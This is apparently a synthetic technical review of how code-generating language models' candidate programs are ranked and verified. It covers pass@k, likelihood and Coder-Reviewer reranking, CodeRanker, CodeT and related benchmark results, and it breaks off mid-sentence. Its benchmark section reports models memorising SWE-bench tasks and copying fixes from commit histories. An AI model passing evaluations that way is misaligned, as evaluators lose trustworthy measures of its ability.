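# Reranking, verifier models and self-collaboration in code generation by language models

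## Why generating several programs creates a problem of choice

Code generation means producing a working program from a description in ordinary language. Large language models, neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, now do much of this work. Given the same request, the same model may write a correct program on one attempt and a faulty one on the next. Researchers have tried to exploit this variation or correct for it in several ways. A reranker is any rule or model that orders a set of finished programs so that the top one can be chosen. A verifier scores a single program for correctness or decides whether to accept it. In self-collaboration, copies of one model take roles such as analyst, coder and tester and pass work to each other until a program is ready.

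Rerankers and verifiers are useful only because a model's output varies, so the place to begin is with where the variation comes from.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A single draw can make a program wrong even if everything after it is sensible, for example when the model writes `<` where the task needed `<=`.

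A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The software divides each score by the temperature T before converting it to a probability, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(score / T). If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, the more likely one rises to 99.9% at T = 0.2 and falls to 67% at T = 2. Ten programs drawn at a low temperature will therefore look much alike. That suits a user who wants one safe guess, but it wastes the other nine attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) measured this trade-off on Codex, OpenAI's early programming model. For a version with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 when the model had one attempt and 0.8 when it had a hundred.

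### Hidden tests and pass@k

Benchmarks test whether a program is correct by running it. Each task comes with unit tests, which run the program on an input and compare the result with the expected one. The model is not given these tests. HumanEval, the benchmark released with Codex, has 164 short Python problems that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. A candidate, one of several programs a model has produced for the same task, counts as correct if it passes every test, although a wrong program can also pass them all.

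The standard measure for several attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k candidates passes the hidden tests. Other names for it are coverage and oracle pass@k, since it is the score that an all-knowing chooser would get. One could measure it by drawing k programs per task and checking whether any passes, but the result would jump about from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n (200 in their experiments), counted the c correct ones and computed for each task

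pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k candidates that contain no correct program. Averaging over the tasks gives the benchmark score.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a task and 3 are correct. Seven of the 10 fail, so pass@1 is 30%. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible groups contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. For k = 8 or more, every group must contain a correct program, so pass@k is 100%. Treating 30% as the chance of success per attempt would instead give a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Chen and colleagues showed that this method is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average.

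### The selection gap

Someone who needs a working program cannot submit five candidates and use the hidden tests to find a correct one. Best@k is the share of tasks solved when a method must pick one of k candidates without seeing the hidden tests. A method that picks at random scores pass@1 on average, and no method can score above pass@k. The selection gap is pass@k minus Best@k, the share of tasks where the model wrote a correct program but the method chose an incorrect one. In the example above, picking at random from five candidates leaves a gap of 62 percentage points.

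A version of Codex that OpenAI had trained further on correct stand-alone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of them. Choosing the candidate whose tokens the model had given the highest probability on average solved 44.5%. This simple rule thus achieved about a sixth of the possible improvement, and its score was 33 percentage points below what always choosing a correct program, when there was one, would have achieved.

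*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how often models produce at least one correct answer when they make many attempts, up to 10,000 per problem. One of its benchmarks was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problem reports from GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. On this benchmark the model works as an agent, reading and editing files over many steps. The result is a patch, a change to an existing code base, and the full record of the steps is called a trajectory. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

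Coverage often rose by roughly equal amounts each time the researchers multiplied the number of attempts by the same factor. Most of the curves fit the formula c ≈ exp(a·kᵇ), where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Even Gemma-2B, a very weak model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% coverage on competitive programming problems over 10,000 attempts. The Pythia models, whose training included less code, solved none of these problems at any number of attempts, so there was no correct program for a selection method to choose.

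All of these figures measure coverage, meaning that an issue counts as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's own tests. This matters for the paper's claim about cost. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.62% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while a single attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a much stronger model, solved 26.70% for $51. Because the DeepSeek result is a pass@5, a user who has no hidden tests gets the saving only by finding the right patch among the five.

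Brown and colleagues studied how well one can choose without tests by using mathematical word problems, for which they had no automatic check. They compared three rules: take the most common final answer, take the answer that a reward model (a model trained to score responses) rates highest, or hold a vote weighted by those ratings. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the harder of their two sets, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest gain from any rule was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The rules' curves flattened at around 100 samples, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as several hundred.

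Voting plateaus because a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts will never be the most common. The reward model scores each answer separately, so rarity explains its plateau less well. There was also sound reasoning to detect, at least on the easier set, where researchers graded by hand 105 written solutions that had reached correct answers and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. The plateau appeared in mathematics and may not carry over to code in the same form, because a program can be run on new inputs, which provides evidence for choosing between candidates that the final answer to a word problem does not.

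Strong models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task of Terminal-Bench V2, a test of command-line work. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time. Having a second language model choose among the five raised this to 86.5%, a little over a third of the possible gain, since a perfect choice would have reached 92.1%. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports a much smaller gain for MiniMax-M2.7 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A single run solved 75.47% of the tasks, and at least one of three runs solved 82.20%. Having a language model choose among the three solved 75.85%, an improvement well within the variation between runs, at 3.5 times the cost.

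### Choosing a program and changing it

One of the HumanEval problems makes the difference between the methods concrete. The task is to add up the odd numbers that stand in even positions of a list, counting positions from zero. For `[5, 8, 7, 1]` the answer is 12, and for `[30, 13, 24, 321]` it is 0. It looks trivial, but a Codex model with 12 billion parameters got it right only 17% of the time. Imagine three candidates:

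- Program A is correct.
- Program B adds everything in the even positions and forgets to check that the numbers are odd. It returns 12 for the first list and 54 for the second.
- Program C counts positions from one. It returns 1 and 334.

A reranker compares the three programs. An execution-based reranker runs them on some inputs, while an execution-free one only reads them. Either kind ranks the programs, perhaps in the order A, B, C, and selects the first. If the model had written only B and C, the reranker would still have put one of them first.

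A verifier can judge a program without comparing it to others. Given only B, it might test the program on the second list, get 54 instead of 0, and reject it. It could also reject all three programs and report to the user that it found no usable one. If it tested B on only the first list, it would accept it. An incorrect program that a verifier accepts is called a false positive. Many systems rank candidates by a verifier's scores, using the verifier as a reranker.

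Self-collaboration can start from one program instead of three candidates. The analyst copy writes down that positions start at zero and that only odd numbers count. Suppose the coder copy still writes B. The tester copy runs it on the second list and reports the incorrect result, 54, and the coder adds the missing condition, which turns B into A. This process could produce a correct program even on a task where every independent attempt would have failed. However, a mistaken report from the tester can also lead the coder to break a correct program.

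Rerankers and verifiers cannot do better than pass@k when they choose among finished programs. In self-collaboration, the model changes the program while writing it, so this limit does not apply. However, the results also depend on whether the model can recognise and fix its own errors, which sampling does not require.

### The benchmarks and where they stand

Most of the early experiments used small, self-contained problems like those in HumanEval. MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) is a Google collection of about a thousand entry-level tasks with three tests each. APPS has 10,000 coding-challenge problems, half for training, and most require a whole program that reads input and prints output. CodeContests consists of competitive programming problems with more thorough tests than those in APPS, but the tests still have faults. When Brown and colleagues ran them on solutions that the dataset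 lists as correct, some of those solutions failed for 35 of 122 problems, in part because the tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several. LiveCodeBench keeps adding dated problems from programming contests, so evaluators can use only those that appeared after a model's training data ends.

Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified both test agents. Terminal-Bench sets long tasks in a command-line shell, where the agent has to handle files and recover from failed commands. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, that benchmark contains 500 issues that 93 software developers helped select from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the code base, and its patch must pass both the tests that failed before the repair and others that already passed.

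In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had assembled in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. First, engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious defects in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Second, the benchmark was contaminated. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original human fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, so they must have seen those tasks in training.

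There are about 82 defective tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had scored 95.5%, according to a table in R&D World (2026). A model that fails fewer than 25 of the 500 tasks must pass most of the defective ones, either by guessing the unstated details or by having memorized them. The defects also distort research on choosing among candidates. If two patches both repair the fault but only one happens to use the name that the tests import, the difference counts toward the selection gap, even though no verifier could have found that name in the task description.

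OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks, as the replacement. Top scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

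The coding results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, include neither set. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1 and 53.3% on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1. DeepSWE uses tasks written from scratch and handwritten tests that check what the software does, according to the post *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*. FrontierCode tests whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real project. Claude Fable 5.2 led the newer FrontierCode 2.0 in November with 49.1%, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Studies of how to choose among candidates have been slower to adopt newer benchmarks. The SWE-VERIFIER experiments, from October 2026, still used SWE-bench Verified.

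## Ranking programs without running them

Running a program is the most direct way to check it, but it is not always practical. The code may belong to an unfinished project, need libraries that aren't installed, or delete files it shouldn't. Someone also has to supply test inputs and the correct outputs. An execution-free reranker avoids these problems by scoring only the text of each candidate. The kind that takes the least computation needs no second model, because it uses the probabilities the generator already computed for each token it wrote.

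### The generator's own probability

The probability of a program y given an instruction x, written p(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In practice, rerankers add the logarithms of these probabilities, which gives the same ranking. They can sort candidates by this sum or by its mean per token. Chen and colleagues tried both on Codex and found that the mean, which gave the 44.5% on HumanEval, clearly beat a random pick, while the sum could do slightly worse than one.

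Ranking programs by the sum of their token log-probabilities favours short programs, including ones that do nothing, because every token has a probability below 1 and so lowers the sum. A program of 10 tokens with a probability of 90% each has a total probability of 35%, while one of 60 tokens with 97% each has only 16%, although each of its tokens is more probable. Using the mean corrects for length but favours repetition. Once a program has printed 1, 2 and 3 on separate lines, the model assigns the tokens of the next line probabilities close to 1, and each such line raises the mean.

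Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, tested these biases by adding useless programs to the real candidates for MBPP problems. One contained only a return statement, and another was a list of print statements that printed the numbers from 1 to 50, one per line. The sum ranked the return statement high, and the mean ranked the print statements high. Models also generate such programs on their own, and the more candidates a model writes, the more likely it is that a useless one will be ranked first. On MBPP, accuracy under both rules fell as the number of candidates grew. Filtering out empty and highly repetitive programs raised the sum's score on HumanEval from 38.1% to about 45%.

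Even without such oddities, ranking by the mean is unreliable. Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023) applied it to a later Codex model in *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*. Compared with a random pick, it raised accuracy on HumanEval from 43.5% to 53.9% but lowered it on MBPP from 53.6% to 51.2%.

Their own method also compares the candidates with each other. It scores each program by the tokens it shares with the others, giving more weight to tokens the model was confident about, and multiplies the result by a factor based on the mean log-probability. This raised the two scores to 56.8% and 59.4%. The method relies on most candidates getting each separate part of the task right, so that the program most like the rest combines the correct parts. If most candidates share a mistake, the method will favour programs that contain it.

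### The probability of the instruction

A bare return statement is a plausible continuation of almost any instruction. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a check in the opposite direction, asking how probable the instruction is if one sees only the program. Their method, Coder-Reviewer reranking, sorts candidates by

log p(y|x) + log p(x|y)

The same model supplies both terms. To get the second, the software prompts the model with the program, followed by a request to describe it, and reads off the probability the model gives to the words of the original instruction. Program B from the earlier example adds up all the numbers in even positions, so the word "odd" in the instruction should be less probable given B than given the correct program A.

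By Bayes' rule, the second term equals log p(y|x) − log p(y) plus a constant that is the same for every candidate. The method therefore penalises programs that are probable whatever the instruction, which is why it counters empty answers. Information theorists call the underlying quantity mutual information.

Chen and colleagues had already tried ranking programs by the reverse probability alone, using a version of Codex trained to write descriptions. This beat a random pick but not the mean log-probability. The reverse probability is also biased, and in the planting experiment it ranked a program highly that consisted only of a comment repeating the instruction. Adding the two terms reduces the bias of each, since a program must score reasonably well on both to rank first.

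Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on six datasets. In 43 of the 48 combinations, the better of two Coder-Reviewer variants beat the better of the two likelihood rules. All five exceptions involved CodeGen models. The gain over the mean-likelihood rule was often modest. For the strongest Codex model on HumanEval, a random pick scored 49.2%, the mean-likelihood rule 60.2%, and Coder-Reviewer with both terms averaged over length 62.5%. The researchers first ran the programs and removed those that crashed, so these main results are not purely execution-free.

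Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation*, extended the idea by considering what else the user could have written. They drew on the rational speech act framework, a theory of conversation in which listeners infer what a speaker means partly from what the speaker could have said but didn't. Someone who wanted program B could have written "add the numbers in even positions", so the user's use of the word "odd" is evidence for A.

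Their method, CodeRSA, works in four steps:

1. The model writes ten candidates and then a description of what each one does.
2. It computes L(I, c), the log-probability of candidate c given instruction I, for every candidate under the original instruction and all ten descriptions. This takes 110 scores.
3. Every pair of candidates meets in a contest. With I₀ as the original instruction and I_A and I_B as the descriptions of A and B, A wins if L(I₀, A) − L(I_B, A) is greater than L(I₀, B) − L(I_A, B). In other words, A wins if replacing its rival's description with the user's words helps A more than the same replacement helps B.
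4. The final score adds a candidate's share of contests won to its average log-probability over all eleven instructions, after putting both on a common scale.

CodeRSA had the highest average accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. With Llama-3-8B on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, it scored 47.8%, against 44.5% for Coder-Reviewer and 34.3% for a random pick. With the stronger Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, CodeRSA raised accuracy from 71.2% to 76.8%. This was less than a third of the possible gain, since at least one of the ten candidates was correct for 89.2% of the tasks. With the same Qwen model on MBPP+, the older Coder-Reviewer method scored 69.6%, almost five points below a random pick.

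The number of scores CodeRSA computes grows with the square of the number of candidates. On one GPU, it took 3.16 seconds per task, compared with 0.42 for Coder-Reviewer and 0.22 for ranking by likelihood. First using Coder-Reviewer to cut the list to five candidates reduced the time to 1.24 seconds.

### Training a classifier on test results

All these methods reuse probabilities from a model trained to write code, not to judge it. Inala, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, trained a separate model, CodeRanker, to judge code. It needs tests and a safe place to run programs only during training.

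CodeRanker is a classifier trained on programs that a code model wrote for the training tasks in APPS, 100 per task. Each program was run on the task's tests and labelled with the result. For Codex, this produced about 70,000 correct programs, 180,000 that ran but gave a wrong answer, and 140,000 that failed to run properly, for instance because they crashed or took too long. The underlying model is CodeBERT, which has 125 million parameters and was pretrained on code and its descriptions. It reads the task and one program together, up to 512 tokens, and outputs a probability for each possible label. CodeRanker then ranks the candidates by their probability of being labelled "correct".

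The researchers compared several sets of labels:

- The binary version distinguishes only correct from wrong.
- The ternary version splits the wrong programs into those with wrong answers and those with execution errors.
- Finer versions divide one of these groups by type of error. Wrong answers fall into nine classes, such as a list of the wrong length, and execution errors into ten, such as an undefined variable. One version also predicts the line where the error occurs.

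The idea was that a classifier trained to predict how a program fails would learn more about the program than one trained to predict only whether it fails. The benefit was small for Codex, where the binary version reached 37.6% on the validation tasks and the ternary version 39.6%. It was larger in relative terms for GPT-Neo 125M, a much weaker generator, where the binary version reached 4.2% and the best finer versions 6.5%. Ranking by GPT-Neo's own probabilities gave 1.0%, which was worse than the 1.4% from picking at random.

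With Codex as the generator, the main results were as follows.

| Tasks | Random pick | CodeRanker's choice | At least one of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS validation | 26.0% | 39.6% | 100% |
| APPS test | 3.8% | 4.5% | 24.1% |
| HumanEval | 26.3% | 32.3% | 88.4% |
| MBPP | 36.4% | 41.8% | 84.8% |

CodeRanker's gain on APPS was 13.6 points on the validation tasks and 0.7 on the test tasks. One reason is that Inala and colleagues kept a task for validation only if Codex had solved it at least once in 100 attempts, whereas three quarters of the test tasks had no correct program to find. This explains only part of the difference. On the test tasks with at least one correct program, a random pick would score about 15.8% and CodeRanker about 18.7%, a gain of about three points. The test tasks were also harder, so correct programs were rarer even on tasks that had some. The researchers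 had also used the validation tasks to choose the best version of the ranker, which tends to inflate the result on those tasks.

The classifier mostly learned to detect crashes. On the APPS test tasks, the share of chosen programs that ran without an error rose from 59.6% to 73.4%, but the share that were correct barely changed. Many of the programs it promoted ran without crashing but gave the wrong answer.

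The random pick is also a weak baseline because Inala and colleagues sampled at a high temperature, 0.8. At 0.2, one unranked Codex program per problem solved 35.2% of HumanEval and 47.2% of MBPP, more than CodeRanker solved by choosing among 100 programs sampled at 0.8. Ranking the programs sampled at 0.2 raised the HumanEval score to 42.7% but lowered the MBPP score to 46.8%.

A ranker's performance also depends on which models produced the errors in its training data. A ranker trained on programs by GPT-J, a weaker model than Codex, scored only 28.3% when ranking Codex's programs for the validation tasks. Training on programs from all four generators in the study raised the score to 42.3%.

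### Training for the top of the list

A classifier can be highly accurate and still select a faulty program. Suppose 5 of 200 candidates are correct and the classifier judges 199 properly, for an accuracy of 99.5%. If the one it misjudges is a wrong program that gets the highest score, the user receives that program.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Top Pass*, changed the training objective to match what the user needs. A user who tries the first k programs finds a correct one exactly when the highest-scoring correct program ranks above the k-th highest-scoring wrong one. Training on just those two programs would waste most of the data, so the researchers relaxed the condition. They take a top-scoring share of the correct programs and a top-scoring share of the wrong ones, and compare every pair across the two groups. If s₊ is the score of the correct program and s₋ that of the wrong one,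 each pair adds

(1 − (s₊ − s₋))²

to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The term is zero when the correct program leads by exactly one point and grows quickly as it falls behind. Low-scoring wrong programs drop out, so training concentrates on the wrong programs most likely to take first place. Low-scoring correct programs drop out too, partly because some may be faulty programs that passed weak tests. The full loss adds 0.3 times the usual classification loss.

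With 200 candidates per task from DeepSeek-Coder, a 33-billion-parameter model, Top Pass solved 9.7% of CodeContests, compared with 7.3% for CodeRanker and 5.2% for an unranked attempt. Lyu and colleagues describe the gain over CodeRanker as a relative improvement of 32.9%, but it amounts to four of the 165 test tasks. The 9.7% also came from the best of 20 settings for the two shares, and the other 19 scored between 7.3% and 8.5%. On the 5,000 test tasks of APPS, where chance matters less, Top Pass again came first with 20.4%, followed by CodeRanker with 19.1% and an unranked attempt with 17.3%.

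Although the researchers trained Top Pass on CodeContests, it also improved results on HumanEval, where it scored 64.6%, against 62.8% for CodeRanker and 60.0% without ranking. The gain on MBPP was much smaller. With one attempt per task, DeepSeek-Coder solved 68.7% of the tasks without ranking, 69.2% with Top Pass and 67.6% with CodeRanker. With five attempts per MBPP task, both rankers made results worse. Five random candidates included a correct program for 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 79.6% for Top Pass's first five. This is probably because programs with similar scores resemble each other and fail together. Jain and colleagues' method counters this by penalising a program for its similarity to those already on the list.

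### Signals inside the model

A model's internal state might contain information about correctness that its token probabilities do not reflect. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for this information in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They showed each model pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one wrong, and recorded the hidden state (the list of numbers a layer computes) at the last token. They subtracted one state from the other in each pair and used principal component analysis to find the direction in which these differences varied most. They scored a new program by its hidden state's position along that direction. Finding the direction takes a few seconds and as few as five pairs.

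In a first test, the models had to pick the correct program out of four. On BigCodeBench, a set of harder problems that use many software libraries, the internal score identified the correct program in 50% to 56% of tasks. Likelihood did so in only 5% to 6%, far below the 25% expected by chance. However, the correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while language models had written the other three. The likelihood result suggests that the reference solutions were written in a style unfamiliar to the models, and this difference in style may also have affected the internal score.

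A second test avoided this problem by having each model rank ten of its own programs. On HumanEval, the method raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score from 64.5% for a random pick to 85.1%, while ranking by likelihood reached 80.2%. However, a single low-temperature attempt with no ranking also scored 85.1%. The results also depended on the pairs used for fitting, and with pairs from MBPP+ the same model's score fell to 28.1%. On BigCodeBench, even the best internal score gave worse results than a single low-temperature attempt for both Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder. The gains were clearer when a task counted as solved if any of the first three to five programs in the ranking was correct.

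Ribeiro and Devanbu also asked the models directly, in separate questions, for a confidence level from "very low" to "very high" and for a true-or-false judgement. On HumanEval, choosing programs by these answers did worse than choosing at random for all four models and both questions. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the scores were 24.8% and 26.4%, against 64.5% at random. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

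### Hardware designs

Ranking programs without running them is especially attractive for Verilog, a language that describes electronic circuits, because testing a design means simulating the circuit. In *The Cream Rises to the Top*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a Verilog reranker called VCD-RNK. They labelled Verilog programs by running tests, had two large models explain whether each program was correct, and kept only the explanations whose verdict matched the test result. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 47,000 of these explanations to analyse a design, generate test cases and judge the design in writing. In use, a syntax checker first removes malformed programs. The model then judges each remaining program several times, and the reranker selects the one with the largest share of favourable verdicts.

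Across nine generators with five candidates each, VCD-RNK raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 50.4% on one benchmark and from 50.0% to 62.9% on another. CodeT, which writes tests and runs the candidates on them, reached 47.6% and 54.1%. The spacing of the scores implies that the benchmarks have only about 28 and 56 tasks, so VCD-RNK's first gain is little more than one task per generator. Its second gain is more convincing, at about seven tasks per generator. Likelihood and Coder-Reviewer, which the researchers could apply to only six of the generators, both had lower average accuracy than an unranked attempt by those six.

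Ranking programs without running them saves less time than one might expect. CodeT takes 1.5 to 5 seconds to write tests and about a second for each run. VCD-RNK takes 1.5 seconds for each judgement, and every extra vote requires another judgement.

### Two programs one character apart

All these methods assume that one can tell from a program's text whether it is correct. A task from APPS that Inala and colleagues use as an illustration makes a good test of this. The program must return the first perfect square greater than a given number, and the instruction gives one example: for 6, the answer is 9. Here is a correct solution:

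```python
def next_perfect_square(n):
    i = 0
    while i * i <= n:
        i += 1
    return i * i
```

Now replace `<=` with `<`. For 6 the program still returns 9, but for 36 it returns 36 instead of 49.

The two programs share nearly all their tokens, so comparing them by overlap barely distinguishes them. Their likelihoods differ mainly because of the one symbol that changed. If the model gives `<=` a probability of 60% and `<` 40%, ranking by likelihood will choose the correct program whenever both are on the list. With the percentages reversed, it will always choose the wrong one. Ranking by likelihood can only make the selection of the model's more probable program more consistent, which helps on tasks where that program is correct and hurts on the others.

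Coder-Reviewer has a better chance, because the words "greater than" fit the first program and "at least" would fit the second. CodeRSA could use the same difference, but only if the model describes the second program precisely instead of writing "returns the next perfect square" for both. CodeRanker would have to detect a wrong answer from a program that runs without errors, the kind of fault it detected least well.

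Such mistakes do cause real models to misrank programs. On the HumanEval task of adding the odd numbers in even positions, Ribeiro and Devanbu found that CodeLlama-7B gave a correct program a lower probability than an incorrect one that started counting from position one. The model's stated confidence was also no higher for the correct program.

The text contains the answer, but a reader has to follow the second program with the input 36, notice that the loop stops when i reaches 6 because 36 is not less than 36, and conclude that it returns 36. This amounts to running the program by hand, which takes more than recognising familiar patterns. Inala and colleagues write that a ranker must "implicitly learn to execute", and they doubted that a larger ranker alone would be enough. One with ten times as many parameters scored 38.6% on the validation tasks, a point less than CodeBERT. A model that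 reasons in writing, as VCD-RNK does, can at least work through such steps one by one. A computer can run both programs almost instantly, but someone still has to choose an input on which they differ, since both return 9 on the example in the instruction.

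## Ranking programs by whether their behaviour agrees

The two perfect-square programs return different outputs for the input 36, but choosing between them this way requires knowing that 49 is the right answer. Several methods from 2022 don't need the right answer because they run many candidates and compare their outputs. If six of ten candidates return 49 for the input 36, two return 36, one returns 48 and one returns 0, these methods choose one of the six that return 49.

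A task usually has one correct behaviour and many possible wrong ones, so correct programs give the same outputs however differently they are written, while wrong programs tend to fail in different ways. The correct programs can therefore form the largest group without being a majority. Suppose 30% of a model's programs are correct and the other 70% divide evenly among seven different mistakes. The correct group will be about three times as large as any other, and a larger sample makes it more likely to come first. But if 40% of the programs share one mistake, a larger sample makes the method more likely to choose that mistake. The argument therefore depends on errors being largely independent.

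### Voting on outputs

AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, first ran each candidate on the example inputs and outputs in the problem statement and discarded those that failed. It then grouped the remaining programs by behaviour. According to *Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation* (To, Nguyen and Bui, 2023), a separate model wrote new inputs, and programs with identical outputs on all of them went into the same cluster. AlphaCode ranked the clusters by size.

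MBR-exec, which Shi and colleagues published the same year, also chooses the program whose outputs match those of the most other candidates. It takes its inputs from existing tests, either the examples in the task or, in one version of the experiment, the benchmark's hidden tests.

### CodeT: counting programs and tests

Both methods use only the inputs of tests. A model can also guess the correct outputs, and CodeT uses these guesses as further evidence. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, had one model write both the programs and the tests. The method has four steps:

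1. The model writes 100 programs for the task.
2. The model writes tests. Its prompt contains the function's header with an empty body, a comment about checking that the function is correct, and the word `assert`, which begins a test in Python. The model continues with an input and an expected output. It does this 100 times, and CodeT keeps up to five tests from each attempt.
3. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group together with the tests it passes is a consensus set.
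4. Each consensus set gets a score equal to its number of programs times its number of tests. CodeT submits any program from the set with the highest score.

With code-davinci-002, the strongest Codex model in the study, CodeT raised accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%. The researchers' reimplementation of AlphaCode's clustering reached 55.1%. The 47.0% baseline is high because it comes from taking the most probable token at every step. According to To and colleagues, picking one of the 100 programs at random would have scored only 37.1%. At least one of the 100 programs was correct for 92.1% of the tasks, so CodeT left a selection gap of 26 points. The paper also compares CodeT's 65.8% with CodeRanker's 42.7%, but code-davinci-002 already scored 47.0% without any ranking.

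CodeT raised accuracy by fewer percentage points on harder tasks. On APPS, accuracy rose from 27.2% to 34.6% for introductory problems but only from 1.8% to 2.2% for competition problems. On CodeContests, with 1,000 programs per problem, it rose from 0.7% to 2.1%, or from about one of the 165 problems to three or four, although the model had written a correct program for 23 of the 165.

CodeT depends on the quality of the tests more than on their number. Ten tests per task were enough to reach 56.5% on HumanEval. CodeGen, a weaker model, scored 36.7% with its own tests and 47.7% with tests written by code-davinci-002. Researchers have since trained models specifically to write tests.

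One HumanEval task shows why CodeT counts programs as well as tests. The function must check whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests. A group of 30 programs that wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold passed 226, because some tests contained the same mistake. Counting only tests would have selected the wrong group, but multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests gives 13,298 for the correct group and 6,780 for the wrong one.

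### Four programs and five tests

*B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives a smaller example, in which the task is to return the sum of two numbers. Programs x1 and x2 are correct, x3 and x4 are wrong, and tests 4 and 5 expect wrong outputs.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 (wrong) | Test 5 (wrong) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
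| x2 (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| x3 (wrong) | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 |
| x4 (wrong) | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | 2 |

A rule that counts passed tests chooses x3, which passes four. CodeT gives x1 and x2 a joint score of 2 × 3 = 6, while x3 scores 1 × 4 = 4 and x4 scores 1 × 2 = 2. CodeT therefore chooses a correct program, even though two of the five tests are wrong.

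If x4 repeats x3's mistake and passes the same four tests, the wrong pair scores 2 × 4 = 8 and beats the correct pair's 6.

### When errors are shared

CodeT assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently of each other, and that wrong programs rarely agree by chance. The first assumption fails when the model misreads the task, because the same mistake can appear in both its programs and its tests, so that wrong programs pass wrong tests.

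Wrong programs can also agree because the task is ambiguous. One HumanEval task is to sort a list in ascending or descending order, depending on whether the "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd or even. The intended sum is the first value plus the last. Four programs in the top group for code-cushman-001, a smaller Codex model, instead added up all the values from the first to the last. A correct group of three programs ranked second.

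With the same model, CodeT failed to select an available correct program on 53 of the 164 HumanEval tasks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined these tasks by hand and attributed 20% of them to problems such as ambiguous descriptions, untested special cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the description.

For six models on HumanEval, To and colleagues examined pairs of programs that gave the same outputs on all the generated inputs. On average, both programs were wrong in 26% of these pairs, ranging from 17% to 37% across the models. The researchers regard this as strong support for the premise, but it is weaker than it seems because matching pairs are most common on easy tasks, where even a random pick would probably be correct. The share of wrong pairs is probably higher on tasks where the choice of program matters.

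Ranking by agreement is also harder with stronger models, because their programs for a task can be nearly identical. In To and colleagues' tests of Claude 3 Opus on HumanEval, a random pick scored 78.0%, CodeT 77.4% and their own method, SRank, 79.2%. Each method differed from the random pick by only one or two tasks. To and colleagues noticed many duplicates among the programs and suggested sampling with more randomness. Agreement between near-copies is poor evidence that any of them is correct, and the same problem can affect a team of agents that all run on one model.

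### B4: what is the best possible rule?

Chen, Hong and colleagues looked for the best way to choose a program from the pass matrix alone, meaning the table of which programs pass which tests. They assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. Four unknown probabilities then describe how the table comes about:

- θx, the chance that a program is correct
- θy, the chance that a test is correct
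- θ1, the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test
- θ0, the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test

By Bayes' rule, the probability of any guess about which programs and tests are correct is proportional to

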